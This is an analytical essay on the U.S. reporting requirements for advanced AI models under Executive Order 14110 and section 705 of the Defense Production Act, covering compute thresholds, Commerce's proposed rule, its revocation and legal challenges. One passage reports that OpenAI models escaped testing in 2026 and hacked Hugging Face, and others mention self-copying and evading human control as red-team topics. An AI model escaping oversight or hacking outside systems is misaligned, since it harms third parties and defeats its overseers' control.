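An ordinary industry survey asks mostly about past years and can take 18 months to produce a report. President Biden tried to use section 705 to keep the government informed about AI models while companies were still planning and training them. He did this through Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, issued on October 30, 2023. Much of the order dealt with other subjects, such as civil rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI. Section 4.2 gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports under the Act from companies working on powerful general-purpose models and from anyone with a very large computing cluster.

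### What developers and cluster owners had to report

The duty on developers covered companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models". Under the order's definition, a dual-use foundation model:

- learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of the data instead of relying on human labels
- has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts
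- works across a wide range of contexts
- performs very well, or would after easy changes, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health

The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards to stop customers from using the dangerous abilities.

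These companies had to report to the government, "on an ongoing basis", their current and planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and who possessed the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they protected the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, and the owner and possessor may differ, for example when a developer stores the weights with a cloud company.

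Finally, companies had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behavior. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance on these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility that a model could copy or spread itself. Section 4.2 did not itself require companies to run the tests, and companies did not need the government's permission to train or release a model.

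The duty to report computing clusters applied more broadly. Any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale cluster had to report its location and total computing power. A university or cloud provider could therefore have had to report a cluster even if it never trained a model of its own.

Section 4.2 also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models. This provision relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law used mainly for sanctions, rather than the Defense Production Act.

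### The thresholds in chips and days

A company cannot easily know before training whether a model will be good at designing weapons, but it can estimate how much computation training will take. The order required the commerce secretary to define technical conditions for reporting, after consulting the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of national intelligence. Until the secretary did so, three interim thresholds applied. The equivalents below are based on Nvidia's H100, a leading AI training chip when Biden signed the order.

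| What the threshold covered | Interim threshold | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations in training | 20,000 H100s for 146 days |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training | 100 H100s for 29 days |
| Computing clusters | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second, in one data center with links of over 100 gigabits per second | About 101,000 H100s |

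An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second (989 teraFLOPS) at the 16-bit precision common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they average 40 percent of that speed. The calculation for 20,000 chips is then:

20,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 7.9 × 10^18 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (7.9 × 10^18) ≈ 12.6 million seconds, or about 146 days

A training run at the threshold would take about 70 million chip-hours. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $140 million, not counting salaries and failed attempts.

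Developers often estimate the number of operations in a training run in advance by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words), then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens would use about 10^26 operations. Companies also had to count operations the same way. The basic step in training multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and Commerce later specified that this counts as two operations. A company that counted it as one would have recorded a run of 10^26 operations as half that size.

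The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower. The 20,000-chip cluster would pass it in about three and a half hours. A cluster of 100 chips would take 29 days, a run that a well-funded university group could afford. Models of DNA and proteins tend to be much smaller than language models, so nearly all of them would have fallen below the general threshold.

The cluster threshold used theoretical maximum speed, so the 40 percent assumption does not apply. Dividing 10^20 by 989 trillion gives about 101,000 H100s. But the order did not specify a numerical precision, and an H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. At that speed, about 50,500 chips would reach the threshold, so the owner of 60,000 could have argued either that they reached it or that they did not.

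A cluster too small to require a report could still train a model large enough to require one. The 20,000-chip cluster has about a fifth of the capacity that required a report, yet its owner could train two models above 10^26 operations in a year. Even 8,000 H100s could finish one such run in about a year. A cluster at the reporting threshold would need only 29 days, so the cluster reports would have identified only those able to train such large models quickly.

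### The survey of January 2024

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at a Hoover Institution event at Stanford that the administration was preparing to use the Act to make technology companies report on safety testing and on models that used a great deal of computing power, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary of the speech, *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline.

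BIS sent the mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. It described the survey briefly that September in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), which did not name the recipients or give their number. The proposal refers to "companies that completed the survey", so some evidently answered, but it does not show whether every leading developer replied or how complete the replies were.

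Few companies could have had a finished model to report. As late as September 2024, BIS thought the threshold of 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The survey was therefore most useful for learning about companies' plans and security.

### The rule Commerce proposed

A single survey could not supply information "on an ongoing basis", so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent reporting system on September 11, 2024. BIS said the information would be "vital" for ensuring that AI met strict standards of safety and reliability and could withstand cyberattacks. It also wanted to know how many American companies could build these models, to judge whether the government needed to encourage more development.

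The rule would have applied to American citizens, permanent residents and organizations, including their foreign branches, and to any individual located in the United States. Its definition of a company explicitly allowed for universities and research centers. A foreign company that trained its models abroad would not have had to report.

A company covered by the rule would have had to:

- email BIS by April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15 about any covered training run or cluster, including those it planned for the next six months
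- answer BIS's detailed questions within 30 days
- correct an incomplete notice or answer within 14 days, and respond to requests for clarification within seven
- confirm each quarter that it had nothing to report, for seven quarters after its last notice of covered activity

This schedule would have been much faster than an ordinary survey, but officials could still have learned about a training run midway through or after it ended. Suppose a developer decides on May 1 to train a model on 20,000 H100s from June 1 to around October 25. The decision comes too late for the April 15 notice, so the developer first tells BIS on July 15. If BIS sends its questions the same day, the developer has until August 14 to answer, when the run is half finished. On 100,000 chips, the same run would take 29 days and end two weeks before the July notice. However, companies usually plan large runs well ahead,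 so many would have appeared in an earlier notice.

BIS kept 10^26 operations as the general threshold but changed what it applied to. The order had counted all the computation used to train a model. The proposed rule applied to "any AI model training run" above the threshold, and defined training to include both the initial stage and later fine-tuning. It did not specify whether a company had to add separate stages together. If a developer used 7 × 10^25 operations for initial training and 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, the total would exceed the threshold but neither stage would. California's later AI law avoids this uncertainty by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains.

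BIS proposed removing the cluster threshold's requirement that all the machines be in one data center, so that an owner could not avoid reporting by spreading a cluster over several linked sites. It also proposed raising the minimum connection speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would exclude some slower clusters, and having owners measure capacity "without sparsity". Sparsity is a chip feature that skips some of the zeros in a calculation, and chip makers often advertise the higher speeds it allows. BIS planned to cover biological models in a separate survey.

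The proposed rule could also have given BIS information about models below the threshold. Once a company reported a covered run or cluster, BIS would have asked about its work on dual-use foundation models, which the rule defined without a minimum amount of computation. A developer with one very large run could therefore have faced questions about all its powerful models, while a developer with no large cluster and only runs below 10^26 operations would have had nothing to report.

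BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It expected them to spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the reports. If 15 companies reported, each would spend an average of about 333 hours a year, or 83 a quarter, compared with 8 to 14 hours for an ordinary industry survey. If only five reported, the average would be 1,000 hours a year, roughly half of one employee's working time. That would still be a small expense for a company spending more than $100 million on a training run.

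### Was the proposal workable?

BIS asked for comments on how often companies should report, how the government should collect and store their answers, and where to set the thresholds. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. SIIA (2024), a trade association that represents nearly 400 information and software companies, acknowledged BIS's national security expertise from its work on export controls.

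The case for a computing threshold is mostly practical. A company can calculate how much computation a training run will use before it starts, and officials don't have to judge how dangerous an unfinished model might be. The threshold also spared small companies from reporting. But the amount of computation is only a rough guide to a model's abilities, which were what the order was really meant to address. A company that used 10^26 operations to train a harmless weather model would have had to notify BIS, while one that trained a smaller model that was good at finding software flaws would not.

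BIS called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" but had not decided how to store it. The confidentiality rule that protects other survey answers would have applied, but the main danger was probably theft, because a collection of training plans and security measures from every leading American developer would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

### Revocation and what remained

The comment period closed on October 11, 2024, and Trump won the presidential election less than four weeks later. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, he signed an order rescinding dozens of Biden's executive actions, including Executive Order 14110, which had been in effect for less than 15 months.

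Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It made American dominance in AI the government's policy and directed three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy, or propose doing so. The review covered the survey and the proposed reporting rule, though the order did not mention either.

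Commerce appears never to have finished the rule. Two policy trackers have entries titled *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies, listed the rule as not yet final in November 2024, and the entry on FR Tracker, a site that follows federal rules, shows no final version. It is less clear whether Commerce formally withdrew the proposal, but a proposed rule does not bind anyone.

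The revocation did not change the Act, including section 705, or President Obama's 2012 delegation order. BIS had based its proposal on both, as well as on Biden's order. Commerce therefore kept its general authority to survey AI developers but no longer had instructions to collect regular reports from them. Another president could issue new instructions without new legislation as long as the Act was in force, though companies might challenge those instructions in court.

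The government has given no clear public account of what it did with the answers to the 2024 survey. Revoking Biden's order did not make them public, because section 705 protects their confidentiality. Officials may have kept the answers, but these would now be of limited use because they describe companies' plans from nearly three years ago, before most of the models now in use existed.

### What the threshold would miss in 2026

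When Biden signed the order, its threshold was above almost every existing model but seemed likely to cover the next generation. In early 2025, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic also said future models would be "much bigger", according to a note quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

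Anthropic's models have since become far more capable. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the models it released that year still took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of the models below the threshold advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and many used considerably less computation, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated the computation used to train Claude. The totals include reinforcement learning and other later training, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so the models would stay below the threshold even if regulators counted every stage.

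If the 2023 order had remained in force with its interim threshold, Anthropic would not have had to report individually on most of its 2026 models, though it has not said which ones. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter replying to backslashN, guessed that the largest, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10^26 operations, which would be consistent with what Anthropic disclosed. If he is right, the order would have covered Anthropic's most powerful models but not the rest. Under the proposed rule, a single run above the threshold would also have let BIS ask about the smaller models.

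The threshold became less useful because developers learned to get more from each operation. If their methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that needed 10^26 operations in October 2023 would need a twenty-seventh as many by October 2026. That is about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, which would take the 20,000-chip cluster between five and six days. The actual rate is uncertain and varies by task, but any steady improvement would weaken a fixed threshold.

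Biden's order allowed for this by requiring the commerce secretary to update the thresholds regularly. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites McCandlish as saying that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 operations as the threshold for regulating large developers since June 2026. The 20,000-chip cluster would reach that figure in about 15 days. The lower threshold would cover many more models, but at a threefold annual improvement, two years of progress would cancel most of its effect.

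McCandlish also blamed the 10^26 threshold for a gap in existing regulation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that OpenAI's models escaped from testing in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, wrote that California's law, which uses the same threshold, did not cover the incident.

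Anthropic's disclosure gave competitors useful information, and McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. Both points make it less likely that the company was simply arguing for rules that suited it, though it does gain some publicity from presenting its training as unusually efficient.

Kaplan expects the problem to get worse. As AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in one training run, even if it didn't limit the pace of its research. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, includes this prediction. If it is right, a government that relied on the 2023 threshold could receive no reports from a leading developer, unless the developer had a large cluster to report.

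### Why training totals reveal little about automated research

A training total measures how much computation went into a model, but not who designed the training or decided which experiments to run. Two companies could report the same total of 2 × 10^26 operations even if human researchers did nearly all the work at one, while AI agents wrote the code, ran the experiments and analyzed the results at the other.

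Much of the research that leads to better models also takes place outside the largest runs. The 20,000-chip cluster could spend its 146 days on one run of 10^26 operations or on 1,000 experiments of 10^23 each, none of which would come near the reporting threshold. The company might learn more about building its next model from those experiments than from the single large run.

The proposed rule would also have left out the computation that AI agents use while doing research. It defined training as a process by which a model "learns from data". An agent that writes code or plans an experiment usually runs on a finished model, so its computation would not have counted, no matter how many copies the company ran.

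A training threshold may miss much of a company's computing activity. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by the researcher Josh You, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At the illustrative price of $140 million per run, that would pay for about 70 training runs of 10^26 operations. Some of the money went on serving customers, so the total does not measure research spending. But Kaplan regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.

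Reports on large clusters would have given the government more information about these resources, since a cluster has the same capacity even if its owner divides it among many small jobs. Some new training methods need large numbers of chips to test, even if the tests are short. But a cluster's location and capacity do not show whether its owner uses it for research or rents it out to customers, and a developer that rents computing from another company might not be the one to report it.

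One important strength of the reporting system was that its duties began with plans and training, so they could apply to models that a company used only internally. This matters because developers can use their newest models for research before releasing them. In November 2026 Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored 186.3 on the company's version of a combined capability index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model, 机器之心 reported. The 2023 order could have covered the unreleased model, which a law that applied only at release would have missed, but only if the model's training passed 10^26 operations.

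BIS might also have been able to ask about automated research directly. The order did not list this subject, though the questions on self-copying and evasion of human control covered related dangers. The proposed rule would have let BIS ask about other "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". Officials could have used that wording to ask what share of a developer's research was done by AI. They could have asked only companies that had already reported a large run or cluster.

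Some developers now measure this themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Reporting the total computing power used to train each model would not have shown that change.

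Even a direct question about automation can be hard to answer, because AI may do some parts of research much better than others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by mid-2026 Claude could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but was much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue. A company could therefore truthfully report that AI ran most of its experiments, even though people still made the most important decisions.

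Kaplan raises a similar objection to a limit based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers use loss to help decide when to slow down. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. A computation threshold can at least include reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not reflect. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track the abilities of finished models, how much AI is speeding up research, and how much humans remain involved.

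Outside experts have found it difficult to assess that acceleration even from inside a company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Officials could use section 705 to demand the redacted material, but they would face the same uncertainty.

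## Was the AI reporting requirement lawful?

An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it binds private companies only if the Constitution or Congress has given the president that power. *The AI Executive Order*, a November 2023 client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, therefore predicted that argument would focus on whether Biden could compel AI developers to disclose anything. Biden relied on a power Congress had granted, so the dispute was mostly about the wording of section 705. Some of the critics' objections conflict with that wording, while others depend on how Biden's order and Commerce's rule used it.

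### Information for what purpose?

On February 2, 2024, a week after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent out its survey, 20 state attorneys general wrote to Commerce Secretary Raimondo in response to a request for comments from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). All 20 were Republicans, according to State AG Report. According to a statement from the Utah Attorney General, who led the group, they argued that the Act lets a president order the production of materials for military defense but not supervise the development of a new technology.

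Critics made the same argument at a House hearing on March 21, recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technology, said Congress wrote the Act to deal with threats to industry's ability to supply what defense needs. He argued that there was no such threat in AI, because the United States led the world, and that the reports would not increase production. When Representative Tim Burchett asked what goods the order told companies to produce, Chilson answered, "Documents containing highly sensitive commercial and cybersecurity information."

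The argument about production fits Titles I and III much better than section 705, which exists to obtain documents. Under a sentence Congress added in 2003, section 705 also covers industry studies. Officials can begin a study without first showing a shortage, since one reason for a study is to find out whether a shortage exists.

BIS and its predecessors had run mandatory surveys of companies under the Act for decades before Biden's order. But when Burchett asked at the hearing whether the government had used the Act to extract information from companies before, Chilson and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, knew of no earlier case. Thierer's claim that the order "flips the Defense Production Act on its head" is hard to reconcile with that history, although the earlier surveys mostly covered what companies could supply, not whether their products might be dangerous.

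Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, makes a more careful case. Mehra concedes that section 705 gives the president significant discretion over AI reporting. But that discretion covers only information that helps the government administer the Act, and Mehra thinks Biden's order was really meant to collect information for future AI regulation. If so, the order had a legal problem, because section 705 does not let a president gather information for laws Congress has yet to pass.

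Commerce justified the requirement in its proposed rule in the Federal Register by tying each kind of report to the needs of the defense industry. The count of companies able to build advanced models has the clearest connection to the Act, because Title III lets the government pay for new production. Reports on safety and security would help officials decide which models military products could rely on. The connection is weakest for evidence of dangerous abilities, which Commerce wanted so that the defense industry could prepare for adversaries with similar models. A test showing that a model could help someone make a biological weapon reveals little about what American industry can supply, though Commerce said it might show a need to invest in countermeasures.

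Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) argue in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* that safety testing is part of production, just as molding and machining are. They cite a 2018 BIS study of suppliers for the C-17 military transport plane that devoted more than ten pages to the companies' physical and cyber security. The study is a good precedent for asking how a developer protects its model weights, but a less useful one for asking whether a model can copy itself.

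On the text, then, the government has the better of the argument about purpose for most of what it wanted to know.

### Does a general-purpose model fall within national defense?

The Act's definition of national defense does not mention AI or computing, so the government had to rely on broader terms such as homeland security and critical infrastructure. For Morrison Foerster's lawyers, the open question was whether the order fit this definition.

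Mehra reads the definition as limited to tangible needs and to immediate or foreseeable threats. Mehra notes that AI was not in short supply, since the market brought in more than $214 billion in the year after the order. Mehra is right that the order's concerns about bias, fraud and lost jobs have no clear connection to defense, but those concerns come from its opening statements of purpose and principle. The section that required reports was about models with dangerous abilities, and two of its examples, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, are homeland security concerns on almost any reading.

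Mehra's reading would also rule out much of what presidents have already done under the Act. Mehra thinks Trump exceeded it in 2020 when he used it to keep meat-processing plants open, and that Biden did so in 2022 when he used it to address the infant formula shortage. This is consistent, but a judge who agreed would have to reject how presidents of both parties have used the Act.

Commerce argued that makers of aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, satellites and radar already used AI, and that dual-use foundation models could improve their products further. Much of this argument was a forecast in 2024, but it would be easier to defend now because the Pentagon has since contracted to use Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose model. Rozenshtein thinks Biden's order makes it harder for an AI company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all.

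Bullock and colleagues add that a White House science council had put "next-generation AI" and "safe and/or secure AI" on its 2022 list of technologies potentially significant to national security. Officials had therefore linked AI to national security before Biden's order relied on that link. But the list cannot settle whether the requirement was lawful, because the executive branch cannot broaden a definition that Congress wrote.

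Several critics also objected that there was no emergency. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, called the order an inappropriate use of emergency powers. Representative Nancy Mace, who chaired the hearing, pointed out that the country was not at war. This objection has little support in the Act's text. Section 705 does not require an emergency, as Bullock and colleagues note, and the Act's statement of policy refers to defense needs in "peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency".

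### Can a survey power support a permanent duty?

Mace's better argument was that AI, if it is an emergency, is not a temporary one, so the powers Biden claimed had "no logical sunset". The proposed rule required quarterly notices with no end date, whereas each of BIS's earlier surveys covered an industry at a single point in time. Even Bullock and colleagues, who thought the order lawful, called the indefinite reporting duty unusual and saw potentially troubling issues of executive overreach.

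Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, replies that nothing in the Act prevents a survey from being continuous. The Act's silence would be a weak argument by itself, but other wording in section 705 supports him. The president may act "by regulation", which normally means setting a rule that stays in force, and may require people to keep records over time, as price regulations did during the Korean War.

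Critics can answer that those records served a price-control program that Congress had created elsewhere in the Act. AI developers were under no such program. BIS described its plan as an "ongoing assessment" of the industry, and the 2003 sentence about "industry studies" more naturally describes a study that ends than one that continues indefinitely. However, under that sentence the information power *includes* such studies, so the power may extend beyond them.

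The duty to define an inquiry's scope and purpose in advance was harder for BIS to meet. The proposed rule listed topics for its questions but said the questions "may not be limited to" them. Bullock regards this flexibility as useful, since BIS could change its questions as AI changed. But after many rounds of questions, a company might reasonably be unsure what the inquiry covered. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security.

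A company might well have lost on this point, because the court in *Westside Ford* accepted a broad definition of scope. That inquiry, however, at least concerned specific regulations. BIS could have made its position much safer by publishing a new statement of scope each year.

The paperwork clearance was another possible weakness. BIS planned to collect the reports under its general clearance for industry surveys and thought the extra work did not require changing that clearance's workload estimates. A developer could have argued that the White House budget office had approved a series of surveys, not a permanent reporting system. Success would probably only have delayed the reports, because BIS could have applied for a separate clearance.

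### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, courts refuse to read an ambiguous law as giving the executive branch an extraordinary power. A judge first considers the history, breadth, and economic and political significance of the power an agency claims. If the claim is extraordinary, the agency must show "clear congressional authorization", not just a plausible reading of the law. Judges are especially suspicious when an agency finds a new and transformative power in an old statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). The Supreme Court has used the doctrine to stop the executive branch from canceling student loans under a law that allowed it to "waive or modify" loan requirements.

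Mehra thinks a court might apply the doctrine to Biden's order. The Act was more than 70 years old, and companies might have had to hire specialists and delay products to comply, though Mehra has no figures for the cost. AI was also clearly a political issue, since state legislators introduced 694 AI bills in 2024 and enacted 80 of them.

At the hearing, Chilson said a president could not act ahead of Congress while it was considering 28 AI bills. Representative Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, replied that none had become law and that the president had to address an urgent subject. That is a reasonable political defense but a poor legal one, because if Biden was doing what Congress had failed to do, he was arguably acting without its authorization. Bullock's defense helps the government more because it relies on a power Congress has already granted.

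The Supreme Court returned to the doctrine on February 20, 2026, when it ruled on tariffs that Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six justices held that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. They disagreed about the doctrine:

| Justices | Did the law authorize the tariffs? | View of the major questions doctrine |
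|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | It applied, and the law was not clear enough |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | The Court did not need it, because ordinary reading gave the same answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | It did not block the tariffs, because the law was clear enough |

Only the parts of the ruling that a majority joined are binding, so the case did not change the doctrine. But the doctrine has more support than the table shows, because all three dissenters had joined *West Virginia v. EPA*, the 2022 decision that Mehra mainly relies on.

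The ruling weakens one of Mehra's suggestions. Mehra expected courts to be more lenient if a president presented an AI reporting order as a response to foreign threats, because the president has independent powers over foreign affairs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergency laws, and that a connection to foreign affairs did not save the tariffs. But only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, and his reasoning there depended partly on the Constitution giving Congress the power to impose tariffs.

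AI reporting is a much easier case for the government than the tariffs were:

| | Tariffs under the emergency powers law | AI reports under section 705 |
|---|---|---|
| What the law says | "Regulate" imports, with no mention of tariffs | Names information, reports and records |
| Earlier use | No tariffs in almost 50 years | Decades of mandatory surveys, but no permanent system |
| Who would bear it | Importers of goods from most of the world | Up to 15 companies, by BIS's estimate |
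| Kind of power | Taxation | Collecting information |

The cost of reporting also looks small. BIS estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year. At $1,000 an hour, the whole industry would pay $5 million a year, less than 4 percent of the illustrative $140 million cost of one training run at the threshold. This figure leaves out indirect effects. Chilson warned, for example, that companies might keep their models small to avoid reporting. But such effects would have to be very large for the economic burden of quarterly reports from a few rich companies to resemble that of a tariff on most imports.

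The doctrine would be a serious obstacle if a president turned reporting into licensing, for instance by banning training runs until BIS had approved them. Section 705 does not mention approval. Biden's reporting section did not require permission or government-run testing, though some critics spoke as if it did. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute told the subcommittee that developers would have to submit to government-run testing, and worried that they would need permission to innovate.

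### Speech and trade secrets

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Mace asked whether developers should have to hand over all their test results, "even those concerning politics or religion". Thierer feared that officials would use the results to pressure companies over speech, and Chilson thought people might avoid using AI to say things the government disliked. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution replied that the critics were confusing surveillance with accountability. Fox News reported that the attorneys general told NIST not to "push a partisan agenda of censorship", but their complaint was more about NIST's guidance than Commerce's reporting requirement.

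No one at the hearing explained why a confidential factual report would violate the First Amendment. Companies routinely send the government such reports, including tax returns. A violation is more likely when officials ask for opinions on disputed subjects. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The state also planned to publish those reports. A question about how a model responds to political falsehoods would resemble California's requirement much more than a question about whether the model can find software flaws.

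The risk of exposing trade secrets and other sensitive information is a strong reason for BIS to store less information and protect it better, but it does not make the reporting requirement unlawful. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation said the rule would put proprietary information at risk, and Mace noted that hackers had broken into Raimondo's own email account the year before. Mace also quoted John Villasenor of Brookings, who had called the planned record of computing clusters a "target list" for foreign adversaries.

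The main constitutional protection for trade secrets applies if the government later reveals them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property and held that the government could owe compensation for disclosing data it had promised by law to keep secret. On that reasoning, BIS could collect a developer's training plans without paying for them but might have to pay if it gave them to a rival. The developer's claim would be uncertain because section 705 promises confidentiality only until an official finds that secrecy harms the national defense.

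### Why no court ruled

The most vocal critics were poorly placed to sue. A plaintiff in federal court must usually show a concrete injury, and advocacy groups had no training runs to report. The attorneys general had submitted a comment but had not sued. Bullock therefore thought any challenge would probably have to come from a leading AI developer.

The companies covered by the requirement did not seem to want to challenge it. Several had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would share some safety information voluntarily. In its comment on the proposed rule, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer questions, clearer definitions and secure handling of its answers. OpenAI wanted limits on what BIS could ask and how it could use the answers. Neither company objected to mandatory reporting in principle, but that does not show that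 the requirement was lawful.

Timing also made a ruling unlikely. Courts generally review final rules, not proposals, and Commerce had not finished its rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In October 2024, Bullock had expected BIS to adopt some version of the rule unless the next administration changed course. The January 2024 survey was already binding, but a company that ignored it to create a test case would have risked criminal penalties.

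### What a future order could do differently

Mehra suggests that a new reporting order should have a concrete connection to national defense capabilities, focus on specific threats, and serve tangible defense needs. Mehra takes the first of these tests from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), in which a federal appeals court looked for a clear link between an order by President Clinton and the law he had cited. But the court struck down the order because it conflicted with federal labor law, so the case gives that test only limited support.

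Section 705 requires only that information be "necessary or appropriate", so a president could probably win in court without passing all three tests, though passing them would still be sensible. Biden's order did little to explain how the reports would help administer the Act, and Commerce supplied most of the reasons more than ten months later. A new order could state its reasons at the start. For example, it might require developers to report how well their models find software flaws so that the Pentagon could decide which models to allow in military networks. That would be much easier to defend than a general request for anything that raised national security concerns.

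Congress could also settle the matter by amending section 705. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* argues that Congress should consider targeted reforms before renewing the Act because of the novel ways it has been used.

Section 705 does not give a president power to control how companies build their models, however well an order is drafted. Mehra's list of lawful options includes requiring developers to evaluate and train models to counter attacks on defense networks or critical infrastructure, which would be far more intrusive than anything in Biden's reporting section. A president could use section 705 to ask whether a developer had done such training, but would need other authority, such as Title I, to require it.

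## The Pentagon's 2026 threat to use priority powers against Anthropic

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use Title I of the Act to make the AI developer Anthropic supply its Claude models without the company's limits on military use. He appears never to have issued an order, so no court has decided whether Title I would have allowed one.

### From a contract policy to an ultimatum

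U.S. intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. The terms allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

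That fall, the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth turned the demand into general policy. In his AI strategy memorandum, he told officials to add "any lawful use" language to every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days, as Rozenshtein notes.

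Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Tuesday, February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might instead invoke the Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

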